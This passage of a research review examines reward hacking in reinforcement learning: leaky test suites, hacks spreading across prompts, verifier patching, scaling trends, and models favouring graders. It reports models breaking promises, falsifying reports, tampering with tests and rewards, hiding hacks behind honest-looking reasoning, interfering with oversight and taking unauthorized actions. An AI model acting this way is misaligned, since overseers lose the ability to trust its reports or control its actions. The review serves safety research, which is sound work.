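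The same 1% hack rate does far more damage on the hard task than on the easy one. Patching 99% of the hacks would raise final accuracy by 82 percentage points on the hard task and 5 on the easy one. Developers should therefore audit their hardest tasks first. On the hard task here, about 900 samples from the starting policy would yield ten accepted responses, about nine of them wrong. The calculation is also a reason to teach a policy the basics before giving it hard tasks. If earlier training raised the correct share on the hard task to 10% and left hacks at 1%, final accuracy would be 91%.

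*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides evidence that real coding models can behave this way. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short Python tasks for 400 steps. In some runs, the reward came from the tests supplied with each task, about three on average. In others, it came from about 100 extra tests. With the small suite, 14.5% of accepted programs failed the extra tests in the first quarter of training, and 15.2% did in the last. The model already made the same kinds of mistake before training.

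Training rewards were 8.4 percentage points higher with the small test suite, but on new tasks the two sets of policies differed by only 0.2 points. Two other small models showed the same broad pattern of inherited errors. Zhang also found that only about half of the apparent false positives were definitely wrong programs, partly because some of the extra tests were faulty. These were short runs on short tasks, and the wrong programs looked like honest attempts, so we can infer little from the result about a policy that tampers with its tests.

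### When prompts share one set of weights

The reweighting calculation treats each prompt separately, but a real policy uses the same weights for all prompts, so what it learns on one changes what it writes on others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows that this effect across prompts can either suppress a hack or spread it.

Their policy is a tiny transformer, with about 100,000 parameters, that answers 64 single-digit multiplication problems. Every answer is one of 100 two-digit strings, so the team could calculate all the probabilities exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer. At one extreme each problem has its own wrong answer, and at the other all 64 share one. The verifier has the same number of errors in both cases.

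If training only reweighted the accepted answers, the share of wrong answers would stay near its starting value of 12.8%. It fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, and averaged 16% when all the problems had the same one, though results varied a lot between runs. The contrast was much larger with GRPO, where the share fell by 10 percentage points with separate wrong answers and rose by 66 with a shared one. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer had an effect.

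Suppose the shared wrong answer is 41. Training on problems that accept 41 makes the model write it more often, and training on problems that reject it makes the model write it less often. As a rough rule, 41 spreads if the proportion of the model's 41s that are accepted is higher than the model's overall pass rate. If 25% of its 41s are accepted, the hack spreads while the pass rate is 15% and shrinks once the pass rate reaches 50%.

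This makes some patches far more valuable than others. The team gave a model both a shared wrong answer and scattered ones, then removed one kind from the verifier, with each patch removing the same number of errors. Accuracy after training was 98.7% when they removed the shared answer and 90.9% when they removed the scattered ones. With a learning rate three times as high, the gap was 38 points (95% interval 22 to 55). The pass rate was above 97% with either patch, so it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

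The setting is very artificial because Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers in the model's earlier training. In a real model, a shared hack would be a common method rather than an identical string. Whether a hack grew or shrank also depended on the learning rate. Still, the experiment shows that counting a verifier's errors can leave out what matters most about them.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a more general condition for hacks to take over. Let p be the pass rate and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Let g, h and n be the average directions in which the weights would have to move to make correct, hacked and rejected responses more probable. Under idealized training,

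growth rate of ln(hacks/correct) = p(1 − p) × [(h − g)·(g − n) + q·|h − g|²]

The last term is never negative, and it grows with q, so the more hacks there are among the accepted responses, the more training favors them. The other term is positive when learning to produce correct responses instead of rejected ones also helps the policy hack. For example, learning the required output format might help with both. If this term is negative and large enough to outweigh the last one, hacks become less likely.

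The gold reward falls when hacks displace correct responses faster than the pass rate rises. If 60% of responses pass and 30% of those are hacks, 42% of all responses are correct. If the pass rate then rises to 62% and hacks grow to 35% of passing responses, only 40% of all responses are correct. In a simulation, correctness kept rising when hacks started at 10% of passing responses, rose and then fell when they started at 30%, and fell throughout when they started at 50%. A pass/fail reward can therefore produce the familiar peak in gold reward once training does more than reweight the responses the initial model already gives.

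The result of the paper's language-model experiment was far from what reweighting predicts. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint that was correct in those two digits but wrong earlier, so the model could pass by copying it. Before GRPO, the model was trained on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. If its own responses matched that mixture, reweighting would make 50% of them correct. After GRPO, 99.4% of its responses passed, but only 2.2% were correct.

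Copying the hint works on every prompt, while Zhang's wrong programs each passed the tests for a single task. Both results fit Li's explanation that hacks spread only if they work across tasks. However, Zhang's false positives held steady instead of shrinking, and nobody has yet measured how widely hacks are shared across tasks in a real coding run.

### Finding hacks takes outside labels

Moya and colleagues also prove that a monitor using only the training record can't determine whether a verifier accepts wrong responses, even if the record contains every prompt, response, verdict and weight update. The record would be the same if every accepted response were correct. This result is the counterpart of Afrin and Shihab's result about ensembles.

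The practical answer is to audit some of the accepted responses. Moya and colleagues use the audits to calculate a change in the weights that would make the known hacks less probable. They remove the part of this change that would affect the pass rate and add the rest to the ordinary training update. The pass rate then rises as fast as before, so any reduction in hacks becomes a gain in correct responses. On the digit task, this raised final accuracy from 2.2% to 97.2% when they audited every accepted response, and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

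Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses would still be far too expensive in a large run. The digit task also has one obvious hack and perfect audit labels. A small audit might miss most hacks if they were more varied, and unreliable auditors could cause the correction to suppress good responses. The method also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response. But the experiment shows that labels on a fraction of the outputs can be enough to correct for hacks that have something in common.

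### Patching instead of retraining

Developers can patch a verifier as the policy finds ways to exploit it, much as they refresh a learned reward model. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes one such patch made during reinforcement learning. The agent had learned to insert increasingly complex code into its outputs, which confused the language model that judged part of each task. The hacking stopped after the researchers added a check on the style of the output.

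Developers can also look for flaws in a verifier before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing (trying large numbers of unusual inputs) because false positives often form clusters that a search can find. Zhang found that 16 samples per task from the untrained model predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80).

A more ambitious approach automates the repairs. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), one model repeatedly looks for ways to pass without doing the task, and another patches the verifier. The system keeps a patch only if known good solutions still pass and a fresh attempt at the task succeeds. The team ran this loop with a relatively weak model on 102 command-line tasks, then had Claude Opus 5 attack the patched verifiers.

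| State of the verifier | Attacks that succeed without seeing the verifier | Attacks that succeed with its code visible | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| One round of repair | 19% | 73% | 83% |
| Repeated repair | 12% | 63% | 91% |

Repairing the verifiers repeatedly worked better than repairing them once using up to 15 successful attacks per task, much as repeated retraining helped Wolf's reward models. But Zeng and colleagues didn't train a policy against the repaired verifiers. A policy in training usually can't read the verifier's code, but it gets many more attempts than these attackers did, and each success makes the next more likely.

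Patches can also block legitimate code. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a repair that blocked a legitimate programming function along with the real exploits, because the system had tested the patch only on a reference solution. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found that 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model rejected the reference solution. A language-model judge classified seven hackable tasks as repaired, but Rajan ran the tests and found that only one was.

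These mistakes are at least easy to detect, since anyone can run a new test on a known good program and a known bad one. A refreshed reward model can't be checked this way, because a new batch of labels changes its scores everywhere. Finding the holes is harder, because a task that today's attackers can't exploit may still have a hole that a better policy will discover.

Continuously patching the verifier during a long run remains the least explored part. *Code-A1* (2026) comes closest to a verifier that changes along with the policy, because it trains a test-writing model and a coding model against each other. Showing that this prevents hacking would require grading the coding model with tests that neither model influenced.

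### More tests and different graders

A test suite works like an ensemble of reward models that takes the minimum score, because a program has to pass every test. Adding tests is therefore like adding reward models, and Zhang's comparison measures the effect directly in reinforcement learning. Going from about three tests to 100 removed the inflated training rewards but made little difference to the policy's performance on new tasks.

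Adding more tests helps only if the hack fails some of them. A program that makes the test run stop early and report success will pass any number of tests, so no disagreement among the results reveals the hack. Reward models in an ensemble usually give at least slightly different scores, but that isn't a reliable warning either.

Graders of different kinds offer more protection because they tend to make opposite mistakes. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based mathematics checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In another study, having a language model review only the answers that the rules had rejected improved the trained policy by 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. This setup recovers correct answers in unusual formats, but it also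 lets a policy earn reward by fooling the language model.

Adding similar language models helps less, because they share errors, as reward models do. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Researchers have proposed ways to account for shared errors when combining judges, but Gupta and Joshi found no test of these methods in reinforcement learning.

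### Limits on the policy

A KL penalty worked poorly in both experiments that varied it. When Yoon and colleagues made the penalty strong enough to stop a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answer quality from falling, its score for meeting constraints rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%. In Li's experiment, a strong penalty preserved the original mix of right and wrong answers, as the reweighting theory predicts. When each problem had its own wrong answer, this lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty kept training from suppressing the hacks as it otherwise did.

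Limiting the kind of response worked better. Yoon and colleagues measured each response's probability under the starting model, given the user's request without its constraints. They set a lower bound using the starting model's answer to the request with constraints and an upper bound using its answer to the request without them. A response that satisfied at least one constraint earned a bonus if its probability fell between the bounds, and a response above the upper bound earned nothing.

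With this method, the same 1.7-billion-parameter model met the constraints 28.8% of the time without losing quality. Without the upper bound, the policy exploited the bonus as another proxy. Simply rewarding more probable responses increased the average answer from 485 tokens to 1,677, much of it repetition, and lowered quality from 4.0 to 1.9. The method also relies on the starting model already answering the plain request well, so it offers little guidance on problems that model can't solve, where the reweighting calculation shows the greatest danger.

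Agents need a further limit, because a policy that can edit files may be able to change its own tests. Zeng and colleagues moved each verifier to a separate environment and copied in only the files needed for grading. When Opus 5 had a list of publicly documented exploits, this separation alone cut its hacking success rate from 95% to 18%. When it could read the verifier's code, the rate fell only from 99% to 96%. Separation prevents tampering, but the policy can still submit wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

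### Where to draw the line

A program that gives partial credit, like the one that encouraged padding, can fail in the same way as a reward model. So can a checker that measures only part of the task. The important division therefore isn't between programs and neural networks, and research on reward models and rubrics applies in these cases.

Pass/fail rewards with isolated holes need their own research. The 2022 scaling laws for reward models relate the gold reward to how far the policy has moved from where it started, but that distance is a poor predictor when the reward comes from a test suite with holes. A developer instead needs to know how often the starting policy already solves the task, how often it already hacks it, and whether the same hack works on other tasks. The first two can be estimated from a modest number of audited samples. The third is harder, but Li and colleagues suggest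 estimating it from the outputs that Zhang released, which would require no new training.

Most defenses for verifiers also haven't been tested the way ensembles and KL penalties have. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tried a defense against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters. They found no training studies on agents' longer tasks, where a policy has the most opportunities to interfere with its grader.

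## Does reward hacking grow or shrink as models and training scale up?

Reward hacking can grow or shrink with scale. More capable models hack less when their extra skill lets them solve the task honestly, and more when the hack takes skill to find. There is less evidence on longer training, but it is more worrying. In one OpenAI run, the model increasingly chose what its grader favored as reinforcement learning continued. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a model that learns to hack also starts to misbehave elsewhere, but they differ in many ways besides model size, so scale may not explain the conflict.

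A laboratory's largest runs increase both capability and the amount of training, so they can't show on their own which one matters.

### Capability: stronger models and smaller gaps

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). The agent sees a specification and tests that check features one at a time. Hidden tests combine the features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The specification requires the combinations too, so Zhao and colleagues count any gap between the visible and hidden pass rates as reward hacking.

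Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. Some failures were unmistakable cheating, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table.

But an agent that worked honestly and built parts that don't fit together would also show a gap between its visible and hidden test scores. Because every model passes nearly all the visible tests, the gap is roughly 100% minus the hidden score. So finding that stronger models have smaller gaps is almost the same as finding that they write better programs.

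Longer tasks had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. People tend to give stronger models longer tasks, so a better model could hack less on any given task but still hack just as much in daily use. Giving the agents more steps to improve their code didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew.

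Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, did train their models, so their evidence is more direct. They trained vision-language models of four sizes to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. One reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusing. Another also scored whether the output contained keywords from a reference answer. A 235-billion-parameter model from the same family then judged which outputs were hacks, such as refusals of harmless questions.

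| Parameters | Reward for form only | Reward that also checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

*Share of outputs that the judge classified as reward hacking.*

Larger models hacked less under both rewards, but the 4-billion-parameter model with the better reward hacked less than the 32-billion-parameter model with the worse one.

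The hacking rate also misses some of the loss in quality. Under the form-only reward, the judge rated 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's outputs worse than its outputs before reinforcement learning, but classified only 18.3% as hacks. Going from 2 to 32 billion parameters cut the hacking rate by more than half, but cut the average loss in quality by only about a third.

Whether reward hacking falls as models grow depends on the training algorithm. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave models 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. As model size increased from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with the DAPO algorithm, but stayed at 67–68% with RLOO and 48–53% with GRPO.

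### Capability: a hack that small models rarely learn

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found that larger models hacked more. They trained Qwen coding models on competition problems, with an incomplete test suite as the proxy and a complete one as the gold reward. The incomplete suite had three known weaknesses that let a program pass without solving the problem. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the proxy and less than 10% on the gold tests.

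| Parameters | Hacks at the end of training | Known hacks that the model could fully explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8% | 10% |
| 7 billion | 48% | 62% |
| 14 billion | 65% | 78% |

The last column comes from asking each model about a fixed set of hacked solutions. The model had to judge whether each solution was correct, predict whether a limited test suite would accept it, and explain how it could pass without solving the problem. In the 14-billion-parameter model's run, these abilities emerged around steps 27, 47 and 103, while sustained hacking began only around step 164.

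The abilities seem to help cause the hacking. When the team removed the corresponding directions from the model's internal activity, hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without a test suite barely changed (61% to 59%). Removing them also reduced partly correct solutions written with the tests in mind, so as a remedy it would have side effects.

Beigi and colleagues report results for three model sizes, too few to establish the threshold-like effect they describe. Hacking rose by about 18 percentage points per doubling in size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and by 17 from 7 to 14 billion, so a steady increase per doubling fits just as well. The two larger models may also differ in tuning. The 7-billion figures match those the paper gives elsewhere for a base model, while the 14-billion model was already tuned to follow instructions. In three model families, instruction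 tuning raised the score in the last column. The setup also lists a 32-billion model, but the paper reports no result for it.

### Skill, opportunity and propensity

These studies measure different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. A policy's hacking rate depends on its skill, both at the task and at finding hacks. It also depends on the opportunities the grader leaves for hacking, and on the policy's *propensity* to hack, meaning how often it chooses a hack when it could also do the task honestly.

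| Study | What the hack requires | What a larger model gains | Hacking with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Often nothing, since poor design also counts | Better programs | Falls |
| Yao and colleagues | Refusing, which any model can do | Better judgment about images | Usually falls |
| Beigi and colleagues | Finding a weakness in the tests | Better programs and better hacks | Rises |

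When a larger model is better at both the task and the hack, the share of its passing answers that are hacks can be higher or lower than a smaller model's. In the reweighting calculation for pass/fail rewards, this share after training depends on the ratio of hacks to correct answers before training. Suppose a small model solves a task 1% of the time and hacks it 0.1% of the time, while a large one solves it 10% of the time and hacks it 0.5%. After training, 9% of the small model's passing answers are hacks, compared with 5% of the large model's. On a harder task, suppose the small model solves it 0.1% of the time and hacks it equally often, while the large one solves it 0.2% of the time and hacks it 2%. After training, hacks make up 50% of the small model's passing answers and 91% of the large model's.

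This can't fully explain Beigi's result. The 14-billion model's gold score reached 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the proxy score rose to 0.86. The model wrote fewer of the honest solutions it could already write, so training did more than preserve the starting ratio.

None of the three studies isolates the propensity to hack. Doing so would require tasks that every model in the comparison can both solve and hack. Anthropic's impossible coding problems come closer than most tests, as long as the model doesn't recognize them.

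Reports on released models also conflict on the trend. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, which tests frontier models, detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model tested with the same setup. The report that Cawley covered in December found that the newest models cheat far less on complex tasks. MIRI cites several sources that describe exploits as taking more steps, and more complex ones, than before. These findings are compatible if newer models hack less often but can carry out harder hacks, in which case the harm per hack could rise even as the rate falls.

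### How to measure siding with the grader

The best evidence on how the amount of training affects reward hacking comes from a run of OpenAI's o3 model. A model that optimizes for its grader's approval behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intent, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two by changing the model's beliefs about the grader.

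The researchers taught the model what the grader rewards by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, memos and papers. They could have put the same claim in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize it as a test. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show an AI model acting on those preferences, so the model has no example to imitate.

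Changing only the belief about the grader wasn't enough. If a model reads that graders reward one style of code and then adopts it, it may have concluded that users want that style too. The team saw this kind of inference in early trials. They therefore set the grader against another party, in four steps:

1. Choose two coding styles that are equally good, such as single or double quotation marks.
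2. Train one copy of the model on documents where the grader prefers single quotes and users prefer double.
3. Train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. Have both copies write code, and subtract the second copy's rate of single quotes from the first's.

If the first copy uses single quotes 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

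For the main results, the team used the difference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the difference in percentages. The first copy's log-odds are 1.39 and the second's are −0.85, so the gap is 2.23. This scale accounts for how little room a rate has to move when it is already close to 0% or 100%.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model GPT-OSS 120B, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the party that the version was trained to please. On three other evaluations, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The original model already leaned that way, so a positive gap doesn't prove that reinforcement learning created the preference. Changes in the gap between checkpoints are more informative than its size at any one checkpoint.

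### What happened during the o3 run

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints, from early to late in a run that trained o3 for capabilities without safety training. They compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law in every possible pairing. With three coding styles and two directions for each of the six pairs, this required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

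Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's advantage over each of its three opponents grew between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps among the opponents changed comparatively little. Two of the four main evaluations showed this growth strongly, but the other two gave mixed results.

The effect was larger in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a particular tool, but couldn't finish the task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed this.

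| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so documents about a grader that rewards finishing changed little. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty made the model far more honest. The model could clearly keep its promise, which is encouraging in one way, but its honesty depended on what it thought would score well. The gap also widened in a second test, where the model faced pressure to falsify reports.

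The team separately examined whether later checkpoints absorb documents better or recall them more often during longer reasoning, and found that neither explained the rise. The small changes in the other comparisons don't rule out these explanations alone, because those gaps were close to zero and would stay there however well the model learned the documents.

The result comes from four checkpoints of one run. Training had also made the late checkpoint more capable, so the experiment doesn't show whether an equally capable model with less reinforcement learning would favor the grader as much. Researchers could test this by training a small model for a long time and a large one briefly until both solve the same share of tasks, then comparing their gaps.

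Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders grew over training, according to the system card cited by Højmark and colleagues. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that thinking about the grader was helping the model score well.

### More training doesn't always mean more hacking

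Siding with the grader doesn't always lead to hacking, because a model that optimizes only for its grade will do honest work if the grader catches every hack. But the two are related. Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for the model based on GPT-OSS 120B, but only from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, notes that Redwood had also judged the Kimi model to be the weaker hacker.

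The effect of further training on the hacking rate depends on the reward. Beigi and colleagues switched their 14-billion-parameter model to the gold reward at step 180, when 40% of its outputs were hacks. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model's ability to explain hacks hardly changed. When they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Fixing a grader during a run therefore reduces hacking while the fix lasts, but a policy that has already learned to hack may exploit the next flaw sooner.

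When Beigi and colleagues fixed two of the three weaknesses, the policy shifted to exploiting the third, which accounted for 85–91% of all hacks after 60 steps.

A low hacking rate early in a run can also mislead developers. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of outputs were hacks, those that scored lowest at explaining hacks had a hacking rate of 5% twenty steps later, while those that scored highest had reached 37%. Testing what a model understands about its grader could give developers a useful warning, at least in a setting like this one with known weaknesses.

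### From hacking to wider misbehaviour

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that hacking can change how a model behaves outside training, which would make it matter more at scale. They took a pretrained model, taught it about hacks through synthetic documents or prompts, and trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's production runs. The model learned to hack, and then also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and attempted sabotage. Its behaviour worsened on all six of the team's misalignment tests once it was hacking in more than 2% of episodes. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well on chat-style tests.

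Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They trained the models on competition programming problems with three available hacks. When prompts described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack in most configurations. When synthetic documents described the hacks instead, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models didn't.

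The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent.

| Model | Source of knowledge about hacks | Open-ended questions | Interfering with oversight | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7 billion | Prompt | 2% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo, 32 billion | Prompt | 1% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | Prompt | 1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo, 7 billion (two runs) | Documents | 3%, 4% | 4%, 10% | 65%, 39% |
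| Olmo, 32 billion (two runs) | Documents | 2%, 3% | 9%, 15% | 25%, 15% |

*Share of misaligned responses in runs without a KL penalty.*

There is no clear trend with model size. The larger Olmo model framed a colleague more often than the smaller one after learning about hacks from prompts, but less often after learning about them from documents. Two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model differed by 26 percentage points. The 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model changed little in the prompted experiment, and its average misalignment score fell when the team accidentally combined prompts and documents.

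In several long runs, the reward also collapsed almost to zero before the model learned to hack again, more reliably than before. The team doesn't know why. With a stronger KL penalty, the models often hacked while their written reasoning described an honest attempt, and they showed less misalignment elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues warn that unfaithful reasoning could also make misalignment harder to detect, so lower misalignment scores may not mean the models are better aligned.

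Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found even less misalignment in larger open models. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, on a wider range of hackable coding tasks. The models discovered the hacks during training, without being given descriptions of them. Both came to hack frequently, and the hacking carried over to some new tasks, especially in coding. However, their misalignment scores stayed close to zero on the six tests from the Anthropic study, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training as well.

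Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov tried to make the model misbehave more generally by telling it that hacking was terrible and that it must never do it. They expected that repeated disobedience might have this effect. Hacking dropped briefly and then recovered, but the model's behaviour elsewhere hardly changed.

### The Opus-size experiment

In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment much closer to frontier scale. The company trained an early reinforcement learning snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 at large scale on 80 production environments that the company knew were hackable. Anthropic considers this a plausible picture of a real run without its work to prevent and detect hacking.

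The resulting model pursued reward in harmful ways. In simulated security tests, it carried out long sequences of unauthorized actions to obtain answers it was supposed to find legitimately, and some of these actions affected outside parties. The snapshot it started from never carried out unauthorized attacks in these tests. The resulting model was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader.

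Yet the model appeared aligned in tests that lacked either a clear grader or a harmful option that would score well. Anthropic found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. Ordinary alignment tests therefore gave little sign of the problem, although the model's written reasoning during the harmful actions focused strongly on scoring well.

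In the 2025 failure, the model's misbehaviour spread to situations where nobody rewarded it, while the newer model misbehaved to get a higher score. Both are Anthropic models trained on production environments, so greater capability doesn't simply produce more of the same misalignment.

### Which explanations remain

The four experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison across sizes.

| Experiment | Starting model | Training | Behaviour elsewhere |
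|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Pretrained Anthropic model | Production coding tasks, after documents or prompts about hacks | Worse on all six tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | Open models, 7 to 120 billion parameters | Competition problems with three hacks, after documents or prompts | Sometimes worse, mainly on two tests |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 | Varied coding tasks, with no descriptions of hacks | Almost unchanged |
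| Anthropic, 2026 | Early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 | 80 hackable production environments | Harmful where a grader would reward it |

Model size alone explains these results poorly. In the open experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model showed some of the worst behaviour, while Kimi, with a trillion parameters, showed almost none. But Kimi was harder to train and learned to hack less thoroughly than GPT-OSS, so it isn't a fair test of how a large model behaves after heavy hacking.

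The documents may contribute to misalignment. In the UK experiment, they made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning began. Perhaps they teach a model to treat hacking as a single trait of bad characters. But MacDiarmid's and Golechha's teams also found some misalignment with prompts alone, so documents aren't necessary. Documents that present hacking as compatible with good behaviour don't seem to prevent misalignment. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), fine-tuning a model on about 56,000 of them didn't protect it against misalignment from later hacking.

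Variety in the training tasks could also matter. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model can memorize three hacks, but that a large variety would force it to learn a general habit of seeking reward, which might then lead to broader misalignment. Anthropic's 2026 result fits the idea of a general habit, since the model sought reward across different tasks. The link to broader misalignment fits the evidence less well, because that model looked aligned when there was no reward to gain, and Yudelson and Ivanov's varied tasks produced almost no wider misbehaviour.

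Another hypothesis is that many open models have a weak sense of self, since they struggle to give their own name, and so may be less likely to conclude from their hacking that they are bad in general. Golechha and colleagues propose giving open models character training (training in a consistent personality) before the hackable tasks. However, MacDiarmid's model had only been pretrained, so character training is unlikely to have caused the strongest result. GPT-OSS and Kimi are also capable of broad misalignment, since they can develop it after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples.

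The amount of reinforcement learning is still a plausible explanation, because none of these experiments varied it alone. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that their runs may have been too short or too poorly tuned. If models side with the grader more often over a long run, as o3 did, short runs on open models could produce models that are good at reward hacking but haven't yet learned to pursue reward in general.

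Some of the disagreement may also come from the tests. Golechha and colleagues used a stricter judge than the original team and dropped two of the six tests, because the original setup often wrongly counted garbled or evasive answers from open models as misaligned. More importantly, a model like Anthropic's would pass most tests that offer no reward for misbehaving. The UK team has published its trained checkpoints, so other researchers could run them on tasks where a harmful action would earn a higher score. If the open models took those actions, it would mean they had learned more from hacking than the first tests showed.

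## Which questions can small experiments answer, and which can they not?

Small experiments can answer questions about mechanisms that work the same way at any size, such as whether discarding old labels makes overoptimization worse. They can't measure how often a frontier policy hacks its graders, because that depends on abilities and training environments found only in the largest runs. For many questions in between, they can show how the answer changes as models grow, but not what it will be at frontier scale.

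### When a small result carries over

A small result is most likely to hold in a large run if it meets these conditions:

- Researchers know the mechanism behind it.
- The effect changes smoothly over several sizes.
- Experimenters can set the quantity that drives the effect to the value it has in a large run.

Correlated errors limit how much an ensemble of reward models can help. The algebra of averaging those errors is the same for reward models of any size, so only the correlation needs to be measured on large ones. But researchers don't agree on how reward hacking leads to wider misbehaviour, so a laboratory can't use another result from an 8-billion-parameter model to predict what will happen in its next run.

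Over the thousandfold range of reward-model sizes that Gao and colleagues tested, the gold reward eroded steadily less as the reward model grew. Policy size had no such steady effect in the Pythia experiments, where the middle of the three sizes did worst. A team that had tested only the two smaller policies would have concluded that size makes the problem worse, while testing only the two larger ones would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

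A trend found in one family of models may also not hold in another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On many tasks outside mathematics and coding, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions. This is a reason to be cautious about research on verifiable rewards, which relies heavily on Qwen models.

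In Li's multiplication experiment, the result depended on how many problems accept the same wrong answer. If an audit of a production run found that one hack works on 5% of tasks, a researcher could build that rate into an experiment on a tiny model. But nobody can build in a policy's ability to work out unaided how its grader behaves. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the o3 test on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect, but a model with less ability or less training might not show it anyway.

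Some quantities that drive overoptimization are easy to set in a small experiment but hard to measure in the large run. For pass/fail rewards, one of these is how often the starting policy hacks. A hack that the policy uses once in 100 attempts has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 samples. In the Qwen experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may have been new, but others were probably rare in the original model.

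### Forecasting a large run from its early stages

Researchers can already predict the proxy reward in the later part of a run from the earlier part. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics problems, and fitted this curve to the results:

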